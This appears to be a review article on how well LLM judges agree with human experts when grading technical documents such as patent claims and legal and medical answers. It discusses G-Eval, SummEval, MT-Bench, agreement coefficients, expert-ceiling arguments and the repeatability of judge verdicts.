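# Reliability of LLM-as-judge evaluation on specialised technical documents

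## How language-model graders work and where they were first tested

In LLM-as-a-judge evaluation, a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chat assistants, grades text that usually comes from another language model. Developers use these judges to compare systems and to choose between drafts, mainly because human graders are slow and expensive.

Researchers first tested the method systematically in 2023, on news summaries and chat answers. It has since spread to technical documents (texts with specialist content, prescribed parts and required links between those parts), such as patent claims and software requirements. In software engineering alone, He, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *From Code to Courtroom*, found 42 studies that used language-model judges: one from 2023, 15 from 2024 and 26 from the first eight months of 2025.

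Before language models were used as graders, most automatic grading relied on overlap metrics. ROUGE, the standard one for summaries, counts the word sequences that a summary shares with a reference text known to be good. Someone has to write the reference first, and a good summary that is worded differently from it scores badly.

### What a judge receives and returns

He et al. define a judge as a function whose inputs are the type of evaluation, the criteria, the text or texts to grade and, optionally, a reference. Each criterion is a quality or requirement, such as readability or correctness. The outputs are a result (a score, a ranking or a choice) and, if the user wants them, an explanation and suggestions for improvement.

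In pointwise grading, the judge scores a single text. In pairwise grading, it receives two texts and picks the better one or declares a tie. Reference-based grading adds a known good answer to either method.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023), an early study, describes the practical consequences of choosing pairwise, pointwise or reference-guided grading. Pairwise grading scales poorly, since ten systems make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. Pointwise grading scales better, but it can miss small differences between two texts, and its scores tend to shift when the judge model changes. A reference helps most where the judge is likely to accept a wrong answer. In 20 maths gradings, GPT-4 failed 14 times with the ordinary prompt, 6 times when told to solve the problem first, and 3 times when given a solution it had produced earlier without seeing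 the candidates' answers.

### G-Eval

In *G-Eval*, Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) turned pointwise grading into a fixed procedure, which they used for tasks such as grading the coherence of news summaries. They ran it with two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) and GPT-4.

A person writes a prompt that describes the task and defines the criterion, with a scale from 1 to 5, then adds the heading "Evaluation Steps" and lets the model continue. For coherence, the model wrote three steps: identify the article's main topic and key points, check whether the summary covers them in a clear and logical order, and assign a score. Liu and colleagues call these steps a chain of thought, which usually means the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The steps are closer to a marking guide, because the model writes them before it is given a summary to score.

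The model then receives the prompt, the steps, the article and the summary, followed by a form with one blank field, "Coherence". It responds with only a number.

That number is not yet the score. Liu and colleagues had noticed that one digit, often 3, tends to dominate a judge's output, and that models return whole numbers even when the prompt asks for decimals. Many summaries therefore tie. Their remedy was to weight each possible score by the probability that the model assigns to it:

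score = Σ p(sᵢ) × sᵢ

Here sᵢ is an allowed score from 1 to 5, and p(sᵢ) is its probability. GPT-4 did not provide these probabilities in 2023, so the team ran each grading 20 times with some randomness and counted how often it gave each score.

Suppose that for one summary the 20 runs give a 3 twice, a 4 twelve times and a 5 six times. The probabilities are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, and the weighted score is 0.3 + 2.4 + 1.5 = 4.2. For a second summary the runs give a 3 six times, a 4 twelve times and a 5 twice, so the score is 0.9 + 2.4 + 0.5 = 3.8. The weighted score ranks the first summary higher, whereas a judge that reported only its most frequent answer would give both a 4.

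### SummEval, the news-summary test

To find out whether such scores mean anything, Liu and colleagues compared them with human ratings in SummEval, a dataset that Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*, had built before LLM judges existed. It holds 1,600 summaries: 100 articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, each summarised by 16 systems from 2017 to 2019. People rated every summary from 1 to 5 on four criteria:

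- coherence: the sentences build on one another and form an organised whole;
- consistency: the summary contains only statements that follow from the article;
- fluency: the individual sentences are grammatical and free of formatting errors;
- relevance: the summary includes the important content and leaves out the rest.

Five crowd workers hired online and three experts rated each summary. The three were considered experts because they had written about automatic summarisation, two in conference papers and one in a senior thesis, and none of the eight raters needed to be an expert on the articles' subjects.

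Over the whole dataset, the correlation between the experts' average scores and the crowd workers' was close to zero. For example, one article described a Buckingham Palace guard who slipped on a manhole cover while a tourist filmed him. One system's summary named the tourist and went on "he lost his footing", as if the tourist had slipped. The experts gave the summary 2.0 for consistency, and the crowd workers gave it 3.4. The experts also did not agree well among themselves at first. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic on which 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.41 after the first round. It rose to 0.71 after a second round, in which they rechecked outlying ratings and could see each other's scores.

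G-Eval's results on SummEval are Spearman correlations, which compare the judge's ranking of the summaries with the human ranking. A value of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The table also gives the correlations for ROUGE-L, a variant of ROUGE, and UniEval, a smaller model trained specifically to evaluate text.

| Method | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
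| ROUGE-L | 0.128 | 0.115 | 0.105 | 0.311 |
| UniEval | 0.575 | 0.446 | 0.449 | 0.426 |
| G-Eval with GPT-3.5 | 0.440 | 0.386 | 0.424 | 0.385 |
| G-Eval with GPT-4 | 0.582 | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.547 |

Liu and colleagues give GPT-4's average as 0.514, although their own four figures average 0.523. Either figure is only a moderate correlation, but it was the best result on the dataset at that point and far above word overlap. On coherence and fluency GPT-4 barely beat UniEval, and GPT-3.5 fell below UniEval on all four criteria. The refinements in the procedure helped a little. Probability weighting raised GPT-4's figure for relevance from 0.511 to 0.547, and the generated steps raised the figure for fluency from 0.403 to 0.455.

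However, on a separate set of news summaries written by either freelance writers or GPT-3.5, G-Eval with GPT-4 scored the GPT-3.5 summaries higher on average, even in the cases where human raters had preferred the writer's. Those raters hardly agreed with each other, so the result is hard to interpret, and Liu and colleagues treated it as preliminary.

### MT-Bench, the chat test

The second early success was in pairwise grading of chat answers. MT-Bench, which Zheng and colleagues released in June 2023, has 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, maths and coding. Each question has a follow-up, such as a request to rewrite the first answer so that every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered the questions, from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, a base model with no chat training. Then 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers in pairs and cast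 about 3,000 votes.

GPT-4 was the main judge. Its verdict sometimes depended on which answer came first, so the team ran every comparison in both orders and recorded a tie if the two verdicts differed. Agreement here means the chance that the judge and a randomly chosen person give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question.

With ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, and people agreed with each other 81% of the time. The 85% figure made the method respectable. When ties count as a third verdict, the rates fall to 66% and 63%, against 33% for guessing. Excluding ties removes many of the close calls and reduces the number of votes behind the GPT-4 figure from 1,343 to 859. Agreement also depended on how far apart the two models being compared were, rising from 70% for evenly matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. The benchmark included LLaMA-13B, a weak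 model, so a fair number of its comparisons were easy.

### What has become of the early tests

G-Eval, SummEval and MT-Bench are now dated, since the GPT-4 of spring 2023 is several model generations old and the SummEval summaries come from even older systems. Even so, *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, November 2026) still used both the SummEval and MT-Bench datasets to examine seven judges, including OpenAI's gpt-5.4.

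On SummEval, the kind of agreement with human ratings reported in 2023 depends a lot on which raters are included. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, had 17 small open-weight models (0.8 to 14 billion parameters) grade all 1,600 summaries. They then estimated each summary's overall quality twice, once from the models' ratings and once from the human ratings. The Spearman correlation between the two estimates was 0.371 with all eight human raters. It rose to 0.408 when the smallest models were dropped, and to 0.688 when the crowd workers were also dropped, leaving three experts. Most of the increase came from changing the human raters. These values are not directly comparable with G-Eval's, which treat each criterion separately.

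Liu, James and colleagues (2026) tested probability-weighted scores in *JudgeMoE* with small open models, including Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. In most runs, these scores tracked human ratings better than the single most likely score did.

The concern that language-model judges favour machine-written summaries now looks weaker. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), five newer models graded human summaries alongside their own and each other's. The human summaries won between 70% and 95% of the comparisons, slightly more than they did with human raters.

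So there is a reasonable case that judges can do roughly what people do with a news summary.

### A device claim

A patent claim is the sentence that fixes what an invention's owner can stop others from making. Here is a short one, adapted from a claim for a mobile phone that Jiang, Scherz and Goetz (2025), in *Towards Better Evaluation for Generated Patent Claims*, use as an illustration:

> A mobile device comprising a communication subsystem, a memory that stores an address database, and a processor connected to the communication subsystem and the memory.

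It names three components, the subsystem, the memory and the processor. It also states two relations, that is, links between components: processor to subsystem, and processor to memory. Now exchange two of the terms in the last part:

> A mobile device comprising a processor, a memory that stores an address database, and a communication subsystem connected to the processor and the memory.

The second claim uses the same words as the first. It is equally grammatical, its terms are as consistent, and it includes all three components. But the processor is no longer linked to the memory, and the address database is now attached to the radio part of the phone. A competitor who builds the device as the inventor designed it could argue that this claim does not cover their device.

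News summaries can contain this kind of error too, as the summary about the palace guard did, but anyone with the article can catch that mistake. To catch the error in the patent claim, a grader has to follow which part connects to which and know, or find in the patent's description, what the processor needs the memory for. The patent experts who worked with Jiang and colleagues gave a separate rating for whether the links between features were correct.

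### The transfer argument

People who use an LLM judge in a new field often rely on results from fields where judges have already been tested. Jiang and colleagues chose G-Eval with GPT-4 to judge patent claims because it had agreed closely with human preferences on other benchmarks. *MindTailor* (2026), a study of emotional-support replies, compares its judges, including gpt-4o-mini, with the 63% and 81% rates of agreement between people on MT-Bench. Others reject this practice. *Dear Algo* (2026), which describes a search and recommendation system, treats a judge as a measuring instrument validated for only one combination of model version, prompt, rubric (the written criteria and scoring rule), scale and settings.

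The reasoning behind the borrowing, which is seldom stated in full, has four premises when applied to technical documents. "Match" means that a judge agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other.

1. Judges match people on news summaries.
2. The criteria of a good technical document are ones that a judge can apply.
3. The judge knows the field well enough to apply them.
4. The quality of the whole document can be read off verdicts on its parts.

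Therefore, judges will match experts on technical documents.

The first premise is about news, so extending the conclusion to documents like the phone claim depends on the other three. For that claim, premise 2 requires that a judge can grade whether "the components are correctly connected" in the same way it grades coherence. Premise 3 requires that the judge knows what a processor does with a memory. Premise 4 requires that a claim is good if its subsystem, memory and processor each pass inspection.

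## How agreement between a judge and experts is measured

Whether a judge matches experts depends partly on the statistic used to measure agreement. Researchers have about a dozen to choose from, and the same verdicts can look excellent on one and worthless on another. The choice matters a lot for technical documents, because a competent draft meets most of its criteria and the grader's main job is to find the few it fails.

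### Pass-or-fail verdicts

Suppose an expert and a judge check a set of patent drafts against the same 100 criteria. Each marks 90 as passed, and they agree on 82 passes and 2 fails.

| | Expert passes | Expert fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| Judge fails | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Percentage agreement is the share of criteria on which the judge and the expert give the same verdict, here 84%. It does not correct for agreement by chance. Two graders who each passed 90% of the criteria at random would still agree about 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 for joint passes, plus 0.1 × 0.1 for joint fails).

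Cohen's kappa corrects for that luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With these numbers, κ = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.11. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula with a different estimate of chance agreement, 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of passes. Here π is 0.9, so chance agreement is only 0.18 and AC1 = (0.84 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18) ≈ 0.80. The reasoning is that graders guess only on hard items, so a lopsided split between passes and fails suggests that most items were easy and most of the agreement was real.

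The same verdicts give 84% agreement, a kappa of 0.11 and an AC1 of 0.80. Kappa is low because the judge caught only two of the ten criteria the expert failed. AC1 is high because both passed 82 criteria, even though the judge missed eight of the ten faults. A judge that passed everything unread would score higher on both agreement (90%) and AC1 (0.89), but its kappa would be 0.

Kappa is also flawed, because it depends on how common faulty items are. A judge that misclassifies 10% of sound items and 10% of faulty ones has a kappa of 0.80 when half of the items are faulty, but only 0.59 when a tenth are, even though its error rates are the same.

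Two other coefficients are common. Krippendorff's alpha compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected if all the verdicts were shuffled. It can handle several raters, missing ratings and partial credit for near misses, but skewed data affects it much as it affects kappa. Its value here is 0.12. Randolph's kappa sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of categories, however the verdicts are split among them, and its value here is 0.68.

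It is safer to publish the table itself, or at least its two error rates, because no single coefficient gives both. This judge accepts 80% of the faulty items (8 of 10) and rejects 9% of the sound ones (8 of 90).

### Scores on a scale

Numerical scores add another difficulty, because a judge can rank documents correctly but score them too high or too low, or match the expert's average score but get the ranking wrong. Suppose an expert gives four drafts the scores 1, 2, 3 and 4. Judge A gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5, which keeps the expert's order but is one point too high for every draft. Judge B gives them 2, 1, 4 and 3, so its average is the same as the expert's, but it swaps the first draft with the second and the third with the fourth.

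| Statistic | What it measures | Judge A | Judge B | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | share of identical scores | 0% | 0% | near misses |
| Pearson correlation | how closely the scores follow a straight line | 1.00 | 0.60 | a constant shift or a stretched scale |
| Spearman correlation | the same, computed on ranks | 1.00 | 0.60 | a shift, and the size of the gaps |
| Kendall's tau | pairs in the same order minus pairs in the opposite order, as a share of all pairs | 1.00 | 0.33 | a shift, and the size of the gaps |
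| Mean absolute error | average distance from the expert's score | 1.0 | 1.0 | the direction of the errors |
| Bias | average of judge's score minus expert's score | +1.0 | 0.0 | errors that cancel out |

Judge A is better for picking the best draft. But if every draft that scores below 3 is sent back, Judge B makes all four decisions correctly, while Judge A passes a bad draft. The G-Eval results on news summaries were Spearman correlations, so they support using judges for ranking but don't show whether a judge's 4 represents the same quality as an expert's 4.

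### The same judge on different statistics

*LLM-as-a-Judge* (Pradhan, Ortan and colleagues, 2025), a study from the legal publisher Bloomberg Law, shows how much this matters in practice. It compared six LLM judges, all now old, with human raters to choose a judge for systems that find legal documents and write answers from them. The test set had 117 queries, including research questions from practising attorneys and librarians, with ratings from 1 to 4. The table below leaves out Kendall's tau because it ranks the judges almost exactly as Spearman does.

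| Judge | Exact agreement | Cohen's kappa | Krippendorff's alpha | AC2, linear | AC2, quadratic | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Mistral | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Prometheus-2 8x7B | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Prometheus-2 7B | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
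| Llama-2 70B | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.68 |

AC2 is Gwet's agreement coefficient for ordered scales. It gives partial credit when two ratings are close but not equal. On a four-point scale, ratings one point apart get 0.67 of full credit with linear weights and 0.89 with quadratic weights.

GPT-4o came first on every measure, but second place depended on the statistic. Llama-2 was second by Spearman correlation and last by exact agreement, at 26%, which is about what random guessing would achieve with four possible scores. Like Judge A, it probably ranked the items much as the experts did but used the scale differently.

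Pradhan and colleagues recommend AC2 over Krippendorff's alpha for skewed ratings, together with a rank correlation. Their reasoning is sound when nearly all ratings fall in one category, as their hallucination ratings did, because alpha's chance correction can then make good agreement look poor. But they also count GPT-4o's 0.78 on relevance in AC2's favour, and a higher value doesn't make a coefficient better. The relevance ratings were only mildly skewed, and much of the gap between kappa's 0.35 and AC2's 0.78 probably comes from the credit for near misses. Changing the weights alone moves AC2 from 0.63 to 0.78. Gwet's coefficients are also the ones that overrate a grader who never finds a fault, as the rubber-stamp judge showed.

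The words used to describe agreement can be as misleading as the coefficients. *AppellateGen* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from 7,351 Chinese court cases, in which a model drafts the appeal court's judgment. DeepSeek-V3.2, a model from 2025, scored the drafts from 0 to 5 on four criteria, and four legal experts graded 50 cases as a check. On whether the appeal reversed the first verdict, the kappa between judge and experts was 0.452. Yang and colleagues call this "substantial" agreement and the overall alignment "robust".

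Most papers label kappa values using a scale that the statisticians Landis and Koch proposed in 1977. On that scale, 0.452 is "moderate", and "substantial" starts at 0.61. The labels are arbitrary, so it is more useful to convert kappa into a number of disagreements. If the 50 cases split about evenly between reversals and affirmations, as the full test set did, a kappa of 0.452 means that the judge and the experts disagreed on about 14 of them.

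The Spearman correlations on the four criteria ranged from 0.453 for getting the facts right to 0.770 for reaching the correct verdict. The highest correlation is the least surprising, because the rubric requires a score of 0 whenever the draft's ruling contradicts the real one, which the judge was given. The lowest is for the criterion covering whether the draft took proper account of new evidence, which is closer to what a lawyer would want checked. Yang and colleagues report a p-value below 0.001 for every correlation, but that only rules out a correlation of zero. With 50 cases, the plausible range around 0.453 is about 0.2 to 0.65. They don't report how well the four experts agreed with each other on these cases.

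### Reliability coefficients for a whole rubric

All the statistics described so far require expert verdicts, which are expensive. Reliability coefficients from educational testing don't, and evaluators have started to compute them on judges' verdicts. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows that these coefficients mostly reflect the texts and the rubric.

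Zhu built 210 short answers to science questions from prepared sentences, each with a checklist of ten elements, so the correct verdict on every element was known in advance. Zhu often replaced a missing element with a distractor, a sentence on the same sub-topic that made a different claim. Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, then judged whether each element was present or absent and returned usable verdicts on 180 of the answers.

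The KR-20 coefficient is high when answers that satisfy one element tend to satisfy the others too. It was 0.5223 on the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 on the correct verdicts. A perfect judge would therefore also score about 0.52, so this value does not measure the judge's reliability.

The reason is visible in a standard form of the coefficient:

reliability = K × r / (1 + (K − 1) × r)

K is the number of elements and r is the average correlation between them. With K = 10 and r = 0.098, the value in Zhu's correct verdicts, the result is 0.52. The correlation r depends heavily on how much the answers differ in overall quality. If all the answers are about equally good, r and the coefficient are both close to zero, however accurate the judge is. In simulations that held the judge's error rate at its measured 4.72%, Zhu raised KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68 by changing only how much the answers differed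 in quality.

Zhu points out that the near-identical values are partly a coincidence. Random errors at the same rates would have lowered the coefficient to about 0.47, but the judge's errors were clustered, which can raise it again. A judge's mistakes can therefore make it look more reliable, which is a further reason for caution. Zhu also cites a published evaluation that treats a related reliability figure below 0.7 as a sign that a model is unfit to judge.

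A second borrowed statistic, the dependability index, can be mistaken for the probability that a pass-or-fail decision is correct. Zhu computed it for pass marks from four to seven elements. For the error-free verdicts, where every decision was correct by construction, the index was between 0.54 and 0.68. The judge's own decisions were correct 90% to 96% of the time.

Separate error rates for absent and present elements show which kind of mistake a judge makes. Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 10.4% of the elements that were absent and rejected 0.1% of those that were present. Its total scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.92 with the correct totals, which is high but does not show that nearly all of its errors came from wrongly accepting absent elements. On average, it credited each answer with almost half an element too much. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the 85 errors,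 so rewriting a few lines might remove many of them.

A judge with this profile almost never raises a false alarm, but it is poorly suited to technical documents because overlooking a missing connection in a patent claim does more harm than rechecking a sound claim.

### The expert ceiling

Experts disagree too, so researchers compare a judge's agreement with experts against the experts' agreement with each other, known as the expert ceiling. The comparison usually serves an argument like this:

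1. Experts agree with each other on a certain share of items.
2. The judge agrees with experts on at least as large a share.
3. A grader that agrees with experts as often as they agree with each other is as good as an expert.

Therefore, the judge can replace an expert.

The ceiling in Premise 1 depends on how the experts are asked to grade, as well as on the experts themselves. *CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found this with six physicians and 300 answers to patients' questions, a third of them written by physicians and the rest by GPT-4 and Llama-3.1 405B. Three physicians graded each answer, sometimes as a whole (coarse grading) and sometimes one sentence at a time (fine grading). The table gives their agreement as Randolph's kappa. For the last column, the researchers combined the sentence ratings into one verdict per answer. An answer counted as incorrect if any sentence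 was incorrect, as relevant if any sentence was relevant, and as mentioning risks if any sentence mentioned one.

| Criterion | Coarse | Fine, by sentence | Fine, combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Communicates risks | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.27 |

The same physicians appear reliable in some columns and unreliable in others. They can check a fact within a sentence, but whether a sentence is relevant depends on the rest of the answer. Agreement about risks was low throughout, and Bologna and colleagues suggest that this is because graders have to work out what the answer should have included but didn't. Many faults in technical documents are also omissions. When physicians' agreement with each other is only 0.24, a judge that matches that level has achieved very little.

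The judge in this study, GPT-4o, agreed with the experts on correctness and relevance about as much as they agreed with each other, and sometimes more. Grading sentence by sentence had helped the physicians with correctness but did not consistently help the judge. Bologna and colleagues recommend such a judge only as a supplement when experts are scarce.

Premise 2 needs a fair comparison, but this one slightly favoured the judge. The researchers compared GPT-4o with the average of the experts' ratings, but compared the experts with each other individually. Averaging cancels out some of the experts' errors, which makes the average easier to agree with. For example, if each expert is right on 90% of pass-or-fail items and errs independently, two experts agree 82% of the time. A judge of the same quality would also agree with a single expert 82% of the time, but it would agree with the majority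 of three experts 88% of the time, and so would appear 6 points better than the experts when it isn't.

The comparison also needs enough items. In *The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026), a GPT-5.5 judge compared pairs of AI-written research reports. To check the judge, the researchers recruited 50 people with graduate degrees and a background in computer science or AI, and assigned five to each of ten pairs. The judge agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. The judge agreed with the majority on 8 of the 10 pairs. Artiles and colleagues conclude that it follows expert consensus more closely than a typical expert does.

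This encouraging result is one of the few such results for a 2026 model on long technical texts, but ten pairs are too few to support the conclusion. The 95% confidence interval for the 68% runs from 54% to 80%, which includes the experts' 58%. Random guessing would match the majority on at least 8 of 10 pairs about once in 18 attempts.

A rough calculation shows that the data leave the judge's accuracy very uncertain. If every pair had one better report and the experts erred independently, 58% agreement between experts would mean that each was right 70% of the time. Even a perfect judge would then agree with them only 70% of the time. On these assumptions, the observed 68% agreement between judge and experts corresponds to a judge that is right on 95% of pairs, and the lower end of the interval, 54%, corresponds to one that is right on 60%.

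There is even less evidence from law. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) collected three sets of excerpts from each of ten European Court of Human Rights cases. The excerpts were supposed to explain why the court had found a violation. Automatic methods selected two of the sets and a lawyer selected the third. A second lawyer and three open models from 2023 and 2024 then each judged whether each of the 30 sets supported the finding and whether it was sufficient to infer a violation.

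The best result was a kappa of 0.40 for Llama-3.1 70B on sufficiency, with a confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.71. Gemma-2 27B scored −0.03 on the same task. Namazov and colleagues conclude that open models are not yet reliable enough for this work, though the interval is too wide to support much of a conclusion about Llama either way. Only one lawyer made these judgments, so the models' scores can't be compared with agreement between experts on the same task. The study reports agreement between experts on a different question, whether a single excerpt supports the finding, and on different cases. Krippendorff's alpha there was 0.73 for one automatic method and 0.53 for the other.

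An agreement of 84% on 100 independent items has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way. On 30 items, the margin is 13 points.

### Random disagreement and shared bias

Premise 3 would be open to doubt even with unlimited data, because two graders can agree with experts equally often but make very different mistakes.

Suppose the experts are right on 90% of items and err at random. Judge C also errs at random on 10% of items. Judge D errs only on one kind of fault, such as swapped connections between components, which makes up 10% of the items and which it always accepts. Both judges agree with an expert 82% of the time, which is exactly the ceiling. For Judge D, this rate is 0.9 × 0.9 for the items it gets right, plus 0.1 × 0.1 for the swapped connections, where it agrees only with an expert who has made an error.

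A majority vote of three experts would be right on about 97% of items, because their errors rarely coincide. Repeating Judge D's evaluation would not help in the same way, because it would miss every swapped connection however many times it ran. If developers used Judge D to select drafts, their collection might fill with drafts that contain this error, because nothing else would remove them.

The human rights study provides limited evidence of such shared error among judges. In one setting, the researchers showed each model the second lawyer's verdicts on four other cases, with the lawyer's comments reworded in formal language. On sufficiency, Mixtral and Gemma agreed with each other almost perfectly (kappa 0.87), but their kappas with the lawyer were only 0.19 and 0.21. These values are uncertain because there were only 30 items, but the gap is large. It suggests that a panel of different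 models can reach a consensus that a lawyer would not share.

Experts can also share biases, which makes the ceiling misleading. In a study by Bologna and colleagues, physicians graded answers written by other physicians for correctness on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.78 when they graded whole answers and 0.99 when they graded single sentences from the same answers. The physician-written answers were shorter than the models' answers, and the researchers suspect that the graders mistook length for substance. A judge with the same bias would agree with the graders more often, even though the bias would make both less accurate.

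Premise 3 holds only if the judge's errors are about as scattered and as harmful as an expert's. Checking this requires sorting the disagreements by type of fault, which can't be done from a single agreement rate.

### The Alternative Annotator Test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned the ceiling argument into a formal test with a yes-or-no result. It deals with the problems of unfair comparison and chance, though not with shared bias. The procedure is as follows:

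1. At least three people grade the same items, ideally 50 to 100 of them, and so does the judge.
2. The tester leaves out one person and checks, item by item, whether the judge or that person is closer to the verdicts of the others.
3. The tester computes the share of items on which the judge is at least as close as the person, and the share on which the person is at least as close as the judge. Ties count for both.
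4. The judge wins against that person if its share is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance, ε, which reflects how much cheaper the judge is.
5. The tester repeats this for each person, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

Suppose two experts pass a claim, a third fails it, and the judge passes it. If the third expert is left out, the judge agrees with both remaining experts and the third expert agrees with neither, so the judge is closer to them. If either of the other experts is left out, that expert and the judge have given the same verdict, so the item is a tie.

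Calderon and colleagues ran the test on ten datasets with six models of the GPT-4o generation, and the results varied widely. GPT-4o won against 90% of the crowd workers who labelled the sentiment of restaurant reviews. On images of skin lesions, all the models that could process images passed on features related to colour but did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders.

None of the six models passed without worked examples in the prompt on MT-Bench and SummEval, the two datasets that established language models as credible judges. The MT-Bench result may reflect the small number of raters as much as the quality of the judges. Each item had only about two raters, so leaving one out leaves a single person to compare with.

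The SummEval result bears on the first premise of the transfer argument, that judges match people on news summaries. Calderon and colleagues used the three experts' ratings and tested each criterion separately. Most models passed on coherence and relevance but failed on consistency and fluency. Consistency, or faithfulness to the article, is the closest of the four criteria to technical correctness. The experts gave it the top score of 5 in 89% of cases, while most models did so in about 30%. Only Mistral-7B passed on consistency, because it too gave mostly 5s, even though it had the weakest correlation with the experts of the six models. Calderon and colleagues explain this anomaly and propose a correction that gives rare scores more weight.

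Adding four worked examples to the prompt led GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro to pass on SummEval as a whole, apparently because the examples showed them how the experts used the scale. So the first premise is true for some judges and some criteria, and it depends partly on calibration.

Calderon and colleagues suggest setting the allowance ε at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts, because experts cost more. The test is therefore most lenient where specialist knowledge matters most, so a judge can pass even if its share is almost 20 percentage points below the expert's. The choice of ε also largely determines the result. Below 0.05, all the models they examined failed on every dataset but one, and above 0.3 nearly all of them passed on nearly every dataset. The researchers accept any value that a tester can justify, and they include the consequences of mistakes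 among the factors to consider. For a patent claim or a safety argument, those consequences would favour a much smaller allowance.

The test also uses the panel as its standard. For pass-or-fail items, the ideal judge under this test always returns the panel's majority verdict, even when that verdict is wrong. A weak panel makes the test easier to pass, so Calderon and colleagues ask testers to report how well the human graders agreed with each other.

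Getting several experts to grade the same documents is often the hardest part of measuring agreement in a specialised field. *AltRA-Test* (November 2026) removes its predecessor's requirement that the same people grade every item. It repeatedly draws samples of items and human verdicts, replaces one human verdict per item with the judge's, and checks whether agreement is no worse than among the human verdicts alone. About 100 items are often enough. Language models passed in about half of the setups with real data. The outcome depended mainly on the task, so a pass on one kind of document is weak evidence that a model would pass on another.

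## Whether a judge repeats its own verdicts

Repeatability is how consistently a judge gives the same verdict on the same item when it is run again or when the prompt is reworded. It is separate from agreement with experts and from validity, which is whether the score measures the quality it is supposed to measure. An agreement rate is usually based on one verdict per item, so if the judge's verdicts vary between runs, part of that rate is due to chance.

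A judge that passes every patent claim is perfectly repeatable, but its verdicts don't distinguish good claims from bad ones. Low repeatability limits how often a judge can agree with the correct verdicts. If a judge gives its usual verdict in 86% of runs, a single run can match the correct verdicts at most 86% of the time, even if the usual verdict is always right. For numerical scores, reliability is the share of the variation that comes from real differences between items rather than from rerunning the judge. If the noise is random, the highest possible correlation between the judge's scores and a perfect expert's is the square root of the reliability, so a reliability of 0.75 allows a correlation of at most about 0.87.

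### Identical runs

Language models pick each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the model always takes the most probable word, so in theory the same prompt always produces the same output.

In *Rating Roulette* (October 2025), Haldar and Hockenmaier ran the same grading prompts three times on each of three open models from 2024 and 2025, at a temperature of 0.6. Self-agreement in the table is Krippendorff's alpha across a judge's runs. The accuracy columns are for the news task, in which the judge decided whether a summary was factually consistent with its article.

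| Judge | Self-agreement, news summaries | Self-agreement, MT-Bench chats | Accuracy, one run | Accuracy, majority of three | Accuracy, no randomness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.63 | 0.51 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 0.56 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Even Qwen3-32B, the most stable of the three judges, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of the chat comparisons. Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that switching off the randomness makes a judge less accurate, but the evidence is thin. The losses are 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points, no more than one standard deviation of the ordinary runs. The gain from a majority vote is larger, at 1.2 to 2.5 points. These figures come from news summaries and general chat, which differ greatly from technical documents, so they mostly show that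 judges are inconsistent even on the kinds of task their reputation is based on.

How consistently a judge repeats its verdict varies widely between tasks. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini (2024) and GPT-4.1-mini (2025) compare two closely matched answers 50 times on each of 29 general tasks. On average, 13.6% of the runs went against the majority verdict. The verdict never changed on about a third of the tasks, but on 28% of them more than a fifth of the runs went against the majority. A majority vote needed 11 runs to match the 50-run verdict with 95% probability. Yagubyan shuffled the order of the answers between runs, so order effects may account for some of the changes.

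Newer judges can be far more consistent. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, graded model answers for signs of misalignment in three runs at temperature zero, and 94% of its scores were identical across all three. Its agreement with a second judge was only moderate (alpha 0.63).

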